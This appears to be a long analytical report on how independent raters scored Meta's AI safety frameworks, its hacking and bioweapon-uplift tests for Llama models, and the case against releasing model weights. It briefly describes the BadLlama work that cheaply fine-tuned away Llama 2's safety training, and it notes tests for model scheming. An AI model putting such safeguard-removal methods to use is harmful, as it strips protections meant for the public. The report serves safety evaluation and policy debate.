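The marks seem to have fallen because the scorers judged the same text more strictly, not because Meta changed its framework. The Future of Life Institute lists an update to the framework on 14 July 2025, three days before SaferAI published its July scores, and no other until April 2026. This explanation may not hold if SaferAI scored an older version in July.

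Such changes matter when scores are close. Under the July weights, the lower mark for the promise to stop development takes 1.3 points off Meta's overall score, and Meta finished only one point ahead of Google DeepMind. The order of those two companies is therefore very uncertain. Meta trailed the two leaders by at least 12 points, so its place below them is much more certain.

Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for each of their 780 scores, so readers who disagree with a score can identify exactly which part of the reasoning they dispute. Readers can't check the AI Safety Index's scores this way.

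A larger limitation is that SaferAI checks whether a company has made a commitment without judging whether it is a good one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a company that earns credit for defining thresholds but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. They also cannot tell whether companies keep their commitments. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card.

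A rating of a company's framework can also understate its safety practices, since the company may do more than it promises. Companies have a legal reason to avoid precise promises, which are easier to break than vague ones, because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. SaferAI responds that the public needs promises precise enough that a company could clearly break them.

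### Other readings of the same framework

Several critics objected that Meta had set its thresholds in the wrong place, an objection that SaferAI's method cannot take into account. The Effective Altruism Forum post on the framework and the Center for AI Policy both raised it soon after Meta published the framework. In the December 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta as the only company whose thresholds were based on outcomes in the world, but in its view the point at which Meta would have to add safeguards was too high.

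These judgments are compatible, because an outcome such as the takeover of a corporate network is easier to understand than an abstract capability level but describes a complete disaster. A company that waits until its model could bring about the whole scenario may overlook a model that makes most of the steps much easier. SaferAI noticed a version of this problem in Meta's procedure for adding new risks to its framework. The procedure starts only when a model "can enable the end-to-end execution of a threat scenario", which Stelling and colleagues called a high bar.

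Stein-Perlman complained that the framework gave no details on risk assessment. SaferAI gave it high marks for threat modelling, which is a different stage of the work. Meta said which abilities would worry it, but not which tests it would run to find them, how hard its testers would try, or what result would count as crossing a threshold.

In September 2025, Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. Meta's framework at the time gave reliable success on such challenges as an example of a worrying ability, but didn't say what score would count as reliable. Meta's staff therefore had to use their own judgment to decide whether 10 out of 40 was safely below that level, and outsiders had nothing to check that judgment against. The Future of Life Institute's staff recorded that Meta's 2026 framework uses benchmark scores for some cyber risks but still has no specific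 performance thresholds for chemical and biological ones.

METR's comparison was the most favorable to Meta, whose framework had all nine elements. METR defines one of them, accountability, as an intention to set up internal and external oversight, which Meta had stated. SaferAI assessed what the oversight consisted of, and gave Meta 0% and 10% for audits.

All of SaferAI's marks above are for the 2025 framework, which Meta has since replaced. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. In the same month, the panel for the AI Safety Index gave Meta a C- for its framework, placing it fourth of nine companies, this time behind Google DeepMind. The institute advised Meta to make its thresholds measurable and to have someone audit the framework. SaferAI had given Meta its lowest marks for the same two things a year earlier.

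### Stanford's transparency index

Meta's best result on any of these ratings came in October 2023, when it ranked first in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index gives companies up to 100 points for disclosing how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* has a chart of the ten companies with Meta's Llama 2 at the top. Llama 2 scored 54, the average was 37, and Amazon came last with 12.

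Within a few weeks in the autumn of 2023, Meta ranked first of ten companies for transparency and last of six for its safety policies. The difference is partly due to Meta's open release of model weights. The Cambridge-led group took off points for unsecured weights, whereas the Stanford team counts access to the model as one of its areas of transparency, and releasing the weights gives outsiders the fullest access.

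Releasing the weights can account for only some of Meta's points, though, because most of the index concerns facts that nobody can learn by downloading a model, such as where the training data came from, who worked on it and how much computing power the company used. Meta's long paper about Llama 2 probably helped its score more.

A company could also score high while disclosing little about dangerous capabilities. Meta ranked first even though the Llama 2 paper barely mentioned tests for them. The index covers many subjects besides risks, so a company can make up for disclosing nothing about risks by being open about the rest.

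By December 2025 Meta had fallen from first to last among the six companies that had appeared in all three editions of the index (2023, 2024 and 2025), according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. OpenAI had fallen from second to fifth, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had risen from fifth to first. Meta was not necessarily the least transparent company in the index, which by then covered thirteen.

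Part of any fall in points came from a harder test. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers revised the indicators and changed how they gathered information. Stanford CRFM reports in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that they also made several indicators stricter, so that a company would earn the point only for useful information. But all six companies faced the same new questions, so the harder test does not by itself explain why Meta fell behind the other five.

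The more likely reason is that Meta had become less forthcoming. It had written long papers for Llama 2 and Llama 3, but Stanford HAI noted that it published no technical report for Llama 4, so the raters had little more than a model card. Stanford CRFM still gave Meta a point for describing how it acquires training data, because the card mentions public posts from Instagram and Facebook and people's conversations with Meta AI.

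Meta dropped from first of the six companies on this index with Llama 2 to last with Llama 4, although the weights of both models were equally freely available. This suggests that publishing weights does not raise a company's score much.

### Meta's rank across the raters

| Rating | Date | Meta's place | What the raters scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index | October 2023 | 1st of 10 | Disclosure |
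| Cambridge-led review | Late 2023 | 6th of 6 | Stated policies, including security of weights |
| SaferAI | October 2024 | In the bottom three of 6 | Plans and tests described in public documents |
| AI Safety Index | December 2024 | 6th of 6 overall, joint 4th on Risk Assessment by letter grade | General conduct; for Risk Assessment, tests as reported |
| SaferAI | July 2025 | 3rd of 5 leading developers | Promises in frameworks |
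| SaferAI's paper | Late 2025 | 4th of 12 | Promises in frameworks |
| Transparency Index | December 2025 | Last of the 6 scored every time | Disclosure |
| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | 4th of 9 overall and on Risk Assessment | General conduct; for Risk Assessment, tests as reported |

Meta's rankings depend partly on how many companies were compared. Fourth of twelve is a higher relative position than third of five, but the companies just above and below Meta were the same both times, apart from G42. SaferAI's later comparison also included smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver, most of which had thinner frameworks than Meta's.

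Even so, Meta did better when raters scored its written commitments than when they scored its conduct more broadly. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explained that they counted only explicit commitments, while other raters also counted model cards and safety research, and that DeepMind had hedged more of its commitments than Meta had.

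Of the ratings in the table, only SaferAI's first rating and the Risk Assessment grade in the AI Safety Index tried to take account of the tests Meta had run. Both placed Meta in the lower half in 2024, and both relied largely on Meta's own descriptions of its tests. SaferAI's later scores do not measure Meta's testing, so Meta's framework would have received the same 21% however thoroughly the company had tested Llama 4, even if it had not tested the model at all.

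## The case that Meta's tests were weak

Some critics faulted the tests themselves rather than Meta's promises, and their objections would apply equally to a closed model. They mostly discussed three sets of tests: CyberSecEval 2, a collection of hacking and security tests for language models that Meta published in April 2024; the tests of Llama 3, which Meta reported that July; and the tests of Llama 4 for severe risks, which Meta described in a few paragraphs of the model card in April 2025.

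The harshest verdict came from Zach Stein-Perlman, whose scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 1% for risk assessment in July 2025.

### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman kept the scorecard until September 2025. He listed actions that companies could take against extreme risks and used public information to score how far each company had taken them. He grouped the actions into seven categories, giving more weight to those he thought mattered most for safety and to those where public evidence revealed most. These were the scores on 13 July 2025 for Meta and the three companies above it:

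| Category | Weight | Meta | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 1% | 32% | 29% | 44% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 2% | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 28% | 37% | 56% | 68% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 0% | 5% | 4% | 12% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 0% | 32% | 13% | 35% |
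| Planning | 6% | 0% | 0% | 26% | 14% |
| **Overall** | | **5%** | **17%** | **21%** | **27%** |

Meta earned about 85% of its points from safety research, and its risk assessment added only about a quarter of a point to the total. If Meta had matched OpenAI's 32% for risk assessment, its overall score would have been about 13%.

Open release explains little of the gap between Meta's score and the leaders' scores. It counts against a company on security and misuse, as it did in the Cambridge-led review, but even the leaders scored badly in those two categories. If Meta had matched Anthropic in both, its total would have risen by less than two points.

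In the final version of the scorecard, Meta's risk assessment score was 6%, the same as xAI's. The difference between 1% and 6% means little, because AI Lab Watch was one person's work and he called the weights and many of the scores judgment calls. When he launched the redesigned site, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that "I don't feel great about the numbers", though he thought them much better than nothing. He endorsed his written criticisms more than his percentages, and readers can compare those criticisms with what Meta published.

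### Risks missing from the Llama 4 card

In November 2025, staff at the Future of Life Institute prepared an evidence sheet on the leading models of eight companies for the next edition of their index. In Meta's column, they wrote "Not Mentioned" for tests of autonomous AI research and for tests of scheming.

Tests of AI research ability measure whether a model could do the work of the people who build such models. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours, and harder research problems written in-house. OpenAI had GPT-5 reproduce machine-learning papers. In his 2024 post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Stein-Perlman recommended such tests as an early warning, because a model that speeds up AI research could quickly lead to models with all kinds of dangerous abilities.

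To assess scheming, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for stealth and awareness of its own situation. The staff applied the scheming heading loosely, giving xAI a "Yes" for testing Grok 4 on deception, flattery of users and persuasion, partly with a ready-made benchmark. Meta could have met that standard with little effort, but its card reported no such tests.

"Not Mentioned" does not prove that Meta ran no such tests. Five of the eight companies had nothing on AI research and four had nothing on scheming, so the omissions put Meta behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not behind the industry as a whole. Meta was also following its own framework, which then covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so critics who wanted more were really objecting to the framework.

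*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* itself contains a better defence. Stein-Perlman accepted that a full test can waste money when a model is nowhere near the ability in question, and suggested that a developer can instead use an easier test that the model would pass well before it became dangerous. Llama 4 may have been far from automating AI research, but to use this defence Meta would have had to run an easy test and report that the model failed it.

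### Tests reported without methods or results

According to the evidence sheet, Meta mentioned expert-designed evaluations of whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious actors plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks. The Future of Life Institute staff found no description of the evaluations' method or scope, and no classification of the risk under Meta's framework.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same staff could cite twelve pages of Anthropic's system card. Anthropic named its tests, which included long virology tasks and attempts to get past DNA suppliers' order screening. It tied the tests to specific levels in its safety framework, gave scores for people and other models, and said it had used versions of the model that do not refuse requests.

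The comparison with xAI is more awkward for Meta because xAI was not a leader in this field. xAI's one-page account of chemical and biological tests on Grok 4 named four benchmarks and gave the model's scores, so anyone could look up the benchmarks and compare those scores with another model's. Meta still disclosed more than DeepSeek and Alibaba, which disclosed nothing on the subject.

A reporting standard called STREAM gives a more exact idea of what was missing. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

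- Threat: which danger the test represents, which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question.
- Construction: how many questions there are, how the developer scores them, and who wrote the marking rules.
- Elicitation: the exact version tested, the safeguards switched on at the time, and the prompts and tools used.
- Performance: typical or best scores, the uncertainty around them, and the number of runs.
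- Baseline: how well human experts do on the same questions, or some other comparison.
- Interpretation: the conclusion, the findings that would have overturned it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them.

Meta's paragraph on Llama 4 covered little beyond the first item, the danger. Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving out the rest. McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details could help an attacker, and suggest showing those to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing that body's statement.

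Missing details can change what a reader concludes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind published its scores on six chemical and biological tests alongside those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see steady improvement but not how worrying the level was. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, which showed that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

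Their study also shows that the standard is demanding. They applied it to some of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, while Google DeepMind never met more than 5 of 19. None of the three reports included a sample question or a full account of the developer's elicitation. Reed and colleagues wrote that some other companies had disclosed too little about such tests for a useful comparison, a description that fits the Llama 4 card.

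Like the transparency ratings, STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy most of the criteria by describing a useless test perfectly.

Researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI had made a similar complaint about Llama 3.1. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) wrote that Meta's public disclosure on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks consisted of "a single vague statement". This was unfair to Meta, which had described its chemical and biological trial over several paragraphs in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. But even that longer account doesn't say whether Meta had removed the model's refusals, a gap that Bowen and colleagues were right about and that the AI Safety Index's staff had also noticed.

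Other researchers applied a much looser standard than Stein-Perlman, who wanted enough information to judge whether the tests were any good. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credits Meta with keeping its promise to report safety evaluations because the card for Llama 3.3 covered cybersecurity, child safety and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Llama 4 card covers the same subjects. Meta did report testing for these dangers, which some competitors did not, so the credit is reasonable if that is all a scorer is checking.

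### How weak elicitation hides an ability

The best-documented criticism of Meta's methods came from Glazunov and Brand (2024), two security researchers at Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown software flaws. They reran part of CyberSecEval 2 and got far higher scores from the same models.

One set of tests concerned buffer overflows. A program with this flaw can accept more data than it has reserved space for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker can use to change what the program does. In each test, a model had to find an input that made a small program print a score that was impossible in normal use.

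Meta gave the model the whole source code and asked for one thing back, the input itself. The model couldn't write out any reasoning, try an input and see what happened, or correct a near miss. No human expert works that way. Glazunov and Brand let the models reason at length, run short scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. They also allowed repeated attempts, with an automatic check on each answer. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, had scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's paper. In the new tests it scored as follows:

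| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a company had treated any score above 0.5 as alarming, tests using Meta's prompt would have led it to declare GPT-4 Turbo safe by a wide margin, even after 20 attempts. The same model scored above 0.5 on its first attempt when it had a debugger and room to reason.

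Small details of the setup also affected scores. Meta's prompt did not mention that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score of a smaller Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over 20 attempts.

Poor elicitation can also hide differences between models. On a single attempt with Meta's prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.01 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.02, which makes them look equally harmless. With tools, they scored 0.04 and 0.71. When elicitation is weak, marginal-risk arguments can be valid only if it holds every model back equally, and here it held back the stronger model much more.

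Stein-Perlman made this episode central to his case against Meta. In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024), he wrote that the company had "very poor elicitation". He returned to the episode in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) and called Meta's reasoning that its tests had ruled out dangerous abilities "totally wrong".

This criticism goes somewhat too far. The jump from 5% to 100% was GPT-4 Turbo's, and Glazunov and Brand tested no Llama model. Meta had concluded from CyberSecEval 2 that language models were a long way from doing well on the benchmark and that, in their present state, they were unlikely to disrupt real hacking and defence. The first conclusion held for only about two months. The second was defensible, although Meta's test could not support it. Glazunov and Brand more or less agreed with it, writing that models still needed substantial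 progress before they would make much difference to a security researcher's daily work. Stein-Perlman also accepted that the model had no dangerous hacking ability.

Glazunov and Brand also praised the benchmark for covering the whole job, from finding a flaw to triggering it, and for making success unambiguous, because the program either crashes or doesn't. Meta had generated new programs so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. But the two researchers found a mistake in another set of tests that made some problems too easy. After they corrected it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score on that set fell from 0.76 to 0.55, which shows that Meta's tests could also make a model look more capable than it was.

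### Meta's reply, and the Llama 3 hacking tests

Meta responded within weeks in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), its paper on Llama 3's cybersecurity tests. The researchers acknowledged that their prompts gave a model no tools and no way to work in stages. They cited the Project Zero results as proof that such help raises scores and said they planned to explore it in future work. They also took the episode as support for their policy of publishing benchmarks for others to improve.

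Meta accepted the criticism but released Llama 3.1 without acting on it. On the exploitation challenges, Llama 3 405B did 22% or 23% better than GPT-4 Turbo (Wan and colleagues give both figures), which Meta described as an incremental advance. But GPT-4 Turbo's score had just turned out to be a severe underestimate, and nobody outside Meta could tell how much Llama's score would rise with a debugger and 20 attempts.

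Stein-Perlman wrote that CyberSecEval 3 "still does no elicitation", although he added that he hadn't read Meta's automated cyber tests carefully. He was wrong about some of the tests. In a simulated ransomware attack, Meta let Llama issue commands on a hacking machine, read the output and decide what to do next. The model found open ports but never broke in. In a phishing test, Wan and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of Llama 3, which isn't trained to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't hide its ability. Human graders gave its messages 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo's.

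Even in the ransomware test, though, Wan and colleagues had not tried basic methods such as prompting the model to reason step by step. They acknowledged this and warned that a skilled attacker who worked harder on the prompts, added tools or fine-tuned the model might do better. To its credit, Meta published most of these tests' limitations in a table, where critics could find them.

Bowen and colleagues also noted that models which Meta described as running "without guardrails" still refused some requests, and suspected that safety measures remained in place. This objection seems to come from a confusion over terms. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, guardrails are separate filters such as Llama Guard, which screens messages going into and out of a model. A model without the filter keeps whatever refusals it learned in training. Still, Meta could easily have stated which version it used in each test,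 rather than leaving readers to work it out.

Meta's competitors had elicitation problems as well, though less extreme ones. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a Claude model, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman gives both examples in the article where he criticizes Meta.

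### What the human uplift trials could detect

Meta's two human trials are the easiest part of its testing to defend. They tested what matters most, whether people do better with the model, and used the internet, which any attacker already has, as the baseline. Some well-known work lacked such a comparison. In an early classroom exercise, students without a scientific background got dual-use biological information from chatbots, but there was no control group to show how much they would have found anyway.

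Meta designed the chemical and biological trial with some care. It recruited both people with no formal training and people with moderate experience, and their plans had to cover every stage from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Teams with Llama also had web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers supplied by Meta, so the complaint about missing tools doesn't apply to this trial. Specialists scored the plans on points such as scientific accuracy and the chance of escaping detection. They used the Delphi method, a structured way of reconciling expert opinions, to reduce individual bias.

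The result also agreed with other research. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews the available uplift studies and reports that all those using internet access as the baseline found no significant increase in risk.

The weakness is that Meta did not publish the number of teams, their scores or the smallest difference that the trial could have detected. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a preliminary study had shown that the sample was large enough for statistical analysis. Stein-Perlman summed up Meta's reporting in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* as "few details; results not reported", though Meta had reported that it found no significant uplift.

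A more recent trial shows how much the numbers can matter. In November 2026 the developer Reflection reported on 20 novices who tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten using its Beam model and ten using Kimi K3, another company's model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Eight people in the Kimi group and nine in the Beam group scored zero, so the averages depended on three people. Readers can see from these figures that the trial settles very little, but they can't tell from Meta's report whether its trial was much better or just as fragile.

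Meta did publish figures for the hacking trial, and they are less reassuring than its summary. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta wrote that both novices and experts had shown "insignificant uplift". Wan and colleagues report that novices using Llama completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase, while experts using it completed 6% fewer phases. None of these differences was statistically significant, because individual results varied so much. Wan and colleagues also warned that the trial could detect only large effects.

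A 22% gain among 31 novices could easily be chance, or it could be real. None of the novices finished every phase even with Llama's help, so the trial shows that Llama did not turn beginners into capable hackers, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

The order of the tasks makes the figures even harder to interpret. Everyone worked for an hour without Llama, then for an hour with it. Practice in the first hour may have improved results in the second, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. But some people were short of time in the second hour, and some were reluctant to interrupt Llama's long answers because they wanted complete output for the observers, both of which would hide a benefit. Meta could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of Llama by giving half the volunteers the model first.

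A null result also goes out of date. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models enabled people with limited training in biology to match or beat experts on computer-based tasks. The tasks were different from Meta's and the models were presumably newer, so this doesn't show that Meta was wrong in 2024. But it means that Meta couldn't rely on the Llama 3 trial to assess later models, and Meta published no trial results for Llama 4.

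### No independent review

Specialists helped design Meta's chemical and biological trial, and Meta checked the results with specialists before drawing its conclusion. But critics wanted a check by people who had no part in the work and could publish any disagreement.

Meta's Llama 3 paper does not report how many teams took part in the trial, whether the model refused any requests, or whether the specialists knew which plans came from teams with Llama.

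Meta was also behind on external testing. According to the November 2025 sheet, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research worked with Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5. The sheet lists no outside tester for Llama 4.

The 2026 index found no independent review at any of the nine companies it graded, including Meta. Outside testers also often have limited access. Bowen and colleagues found that these testers mostly worked with models whose safeguards were still on, so they too could miss abilities that the safeguards were hiding.

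Outside evaluators may also depend on the company they are supposed to check. For its 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute began asking companies about financial ties to their evaluators, any role in governance, and whether an evaluator relied on the company for business.

Meta got something close to an independent review of CyberSecEval 2. Glazunov and Brand, who worked for a competitor, reproduced Meta's results before criticising them, and found both the restrictive prompt and the problems that were too easy. They could do this because Meta had published the benchmark, and Meta later released all the automated parts of CyberSecEval 3 as well. Few of other developers' private tests can be corrected this way. But the review came after Meta had announced its conclusions, and nobody could do the same for the chemical and biological trial because Meta had published no data to check.

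### No result that would have stopped a release

Meta reported that Llama 3 gave no significant uplift, but it never said how much uplift would have changed its plans. "Significant" is ambiguous here, since a statistically significant effect may be too small to matter, and a small trial can miss an effect large enough to be dangerous. A company that doesn't set a threshold in advance can interpret almost any result as reassuring.

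*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) identifies the same problem, a lack of well-defined criteria, in earlier uplift studies in general. It proposes setting these criteria beforehand, including minimum and maximum levels of education and experience for participants. It also requires that the uplift concern weapons capable of causing at least 100 casualties. Meta had done part of this by defining two skill levels for its teams, but it had not set how much uplift would count as too much.

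Meta's general answer, in its 2025 framework, was that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough for definitive numbers. That is probably true, and it is a good reason not to treat any single score as proof of danger. But Stein-Perlman had already suggested in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* that a developer that can't say where danger begins could choose a lower score that is still safe and promise to reassess if a model reaches it.

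The leading companies did little better. OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities because they scored too low on professional-level challenges. But one of its systems had solved 70% of them, and Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI didn't say what score would be high enough. He also found that Google DeepMind gave no thresholds for its hacking tests, and that Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three companies had specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions about chemical and biological risk.

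Meta could easily have set such a trigger for Llama 3. If it had promised to run a larger trial whenever novices completed at least 20% more of an attack with the model's help, it would have had to run one, because the increase in its own test was 22%.

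## The case against releasing the weights at all

Some critics think Meta would have been wrong to publish Llama's weights even if it had tested the models perfectly. Their argument has four premises:

1. Once strangers have copied the weights, nobody can recall them.
2. Those strangers can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.
3. The developer can no longer see how people use the model or block those who misuse it.
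4. New techniques can make the model more capable after the developer has finished testing it.

The developer of a closed model can make up for a mistaken risk assessment by adding safeguards or switching the model off. If the four premises hold, a developer that publishes weights has to get the assessment right the first time, for every use anyone will ever find for the model.

### Who objected, and when

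The first prominent complaint followed a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and in early March someone posted the weights on a public forum. On 6 June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complaining that Meta appeared to have released the model without any meaningful risk assessment and with few protections against abuse. They also argued that companies could control centralised models better than open ones, at least at that stage of the technology. Six weeks after the letter, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

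On 29 September 2023, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, led a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco. The protesters called Meta's releases "irreversible proliferation", a phrase that makes the first premise central to the case.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has compared releasing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. He argues that the cost of training a large model keeps most criminals from building one, but fine-tuning a finished model is cheap. He was talking about large models in general, but Meta was then the best-known American company releasing their weights.

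Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index made a similar criticism of Meta in December 2024. The institute reported it as the panel's view without naming anyone, so it can't be attributed to individual members such as Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell.

*Beyond the binary*, a mid-2025 paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argued that developers should publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. It criticised Meta for releasing Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against the company's own safety framework.

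### Copies that nobody can recall

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that released weights cannot be recalled. CFG says there is no "undo button". When LLaMA leaked earlier, Meta sent takedown notices to websites that helped people get the model, but copies kept circulating.

A licence is a weak substitute for being able to recall the weights. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but CFG notes that people allegedly used the models for that anyway. Meta can sue a company that breaks the terms, but a lawsuit is little help against an anonymous user or a foreign army.

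The premise overstates how many people can use the weights they copy. Llama 3.1 405B's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. Compressed versions need less, and anyone can rent a large server, so the memory requirement would slow down an amateur more than an organised group.

Keeping weights private lowers the chance of losing control of them but doesn't remove it. A closed model can also become impossible to recall if someone steals it. LLaMA leaked from a programme meant only for researchers, and AI Lab Watch gave even the leading closed developers very low marks for security.

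Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, which is a reason to wait. A developer that holds the weights back can still release them next year. Waiting is therefore more valuable when the developer is less sure what the model can do, but it also means that researchers and small companies lose a year's use of the model.

Nobody can recall released weights, however capable the model is, but this matters very little for a weak model. It makes a release dangerous only if the model has, or may later gain, an ability that could do serious harm.

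### Refusals that strangers can train away

Strong evidence supports the second premise, and some of it comes from Meta's own models. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Unlike a jailbreaker, they did not have to trick the model again with every request. Anyone who retrains a model this way can also share the result.

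People can also weaken the safeguards by accident. CFG cites research in which small, seemingly harmless fine-tuning changes damaged a model's safety training, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the damage. A hospital or school that fine-tunes a model could therefore make it less safe without realising it.

Researchers are working on safeguards that would survive retraining. Tampering Attack Resistance adds defences meant to be hard to remove. Machine unlearning tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, so that safety depends less on the model refusing requests. CFG considers both methods promising but early-stage, and says it is unclear whether unlearning can withstand a determined effort to teach the model that knowledge again.

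People regularly jailbreak closed models, so the difference in safety between open and closed models is smaller than a comparison between "no safeguards" and "safeguards" suggests. It is still substantial, because the developers of closed models can add filters, study successful attacks and change the defences the next day.

The second premise matters much less if the model has few dangerous capabilities, because refusals can only withhold what the model is able to do. If Meta's trials of Llama 3 were right, someone who removed its refusals would gain little dangerous capability.

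Meta later reached a different conclusion about a stronger model, Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* rates the model's chemical and biological abilities before safeguards as likely in the "high risk" category. Meta then added several layers of protection and released the model without publishing its weights. If Meta had published them, people could have removed the refusals and run the model without the other protections, so the relevant risk would have been the risk before safeguards. Meta's own assessment of Muse Spark therefore supports the critics' second premise.

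### Users the developer can't see

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can see what people ask the model, look for patterns across many requests and ban accounts. None of these checks apply to someone who runs published weights on their own machine.

Meta has itself relied on this kind of control. It rated the remaining risk of Muse Spark Contemplating, a later version of the model, as "moderate or lower" after safeguards. Meta based that rating on the model's use as a chat interface within its own assistant, and could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, so the rating would not carry over to a downloadable copy.

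Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can keep logs and ban customers just as a closed developer can. But the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to run a private copy, which no company monitors. The same privacy benefits doctors and lawyers with confidential files, and no developer can offer it to them without also offering it to criminals.

This premise depends less than the other three on a model being very powerful. A fairly weak model can write ten thousand friendly messages for a fraudster to send to lonely people, and refusals won't prevent this because each message may look innocent. A developer that keeps the weights private could still notice one account sending thousands of similar requests. Releasing the weights removes that ability, which causes some harm even if the model could never help build a weapon. This doesn't settle whether the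 harm outweighs the benefits of open release, and most of the criticism of Meta in this area has concerned much larger disasters.

Monitoring can also miss misuse, because a careful attacker can spread requests over several accounts or disguise them as legitimate research. A fair comparison is between open release and closed services as companies actually monitor them, but critics of open release sometimes assume an ideal closed service.

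### Abilities that grow after the tests

The fourth premise makes the other three much more serious. Without it, a developer could test a model thoroughly, remove its refusals to see the worst case, and publish the weights if the results were reassuring. But if people can keep improving the model after release, those results may no longer hold.

Glazunov and Brand greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking scores on CyberSecEval 2 without changing its weights, which gives an idea of how large the change can be. OpenAI could have restricted the model in response, an option a developer no longer has once it publishes the weights.

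In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed many improvements of this kind, including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Most improved a model's results more than training it with five times the computing power would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Outsiders can quickly add a major ability to a model once its weights are published, as happened with Llama 3.3. Meta released it in December 2024, and about six weeks later the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a version fine-tuned on worked solutions from its own reasoning model, R1. In DeepSeek's tests, this version solved 70% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Meta couldn't have tested this version before releasing Llama 3.3, because R1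 had not yet come out. The example concerns mathematics, and doesn't show that Llama became more useful to a terrorist.

Such improvements have limits. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, then published the weights in November 2019. People have had seven years to improve it, and nobody has made it dangerous in the way Meta's critics worry about. Later techniques can bring out or add to a model's abilities, but they can't make every small model strong.

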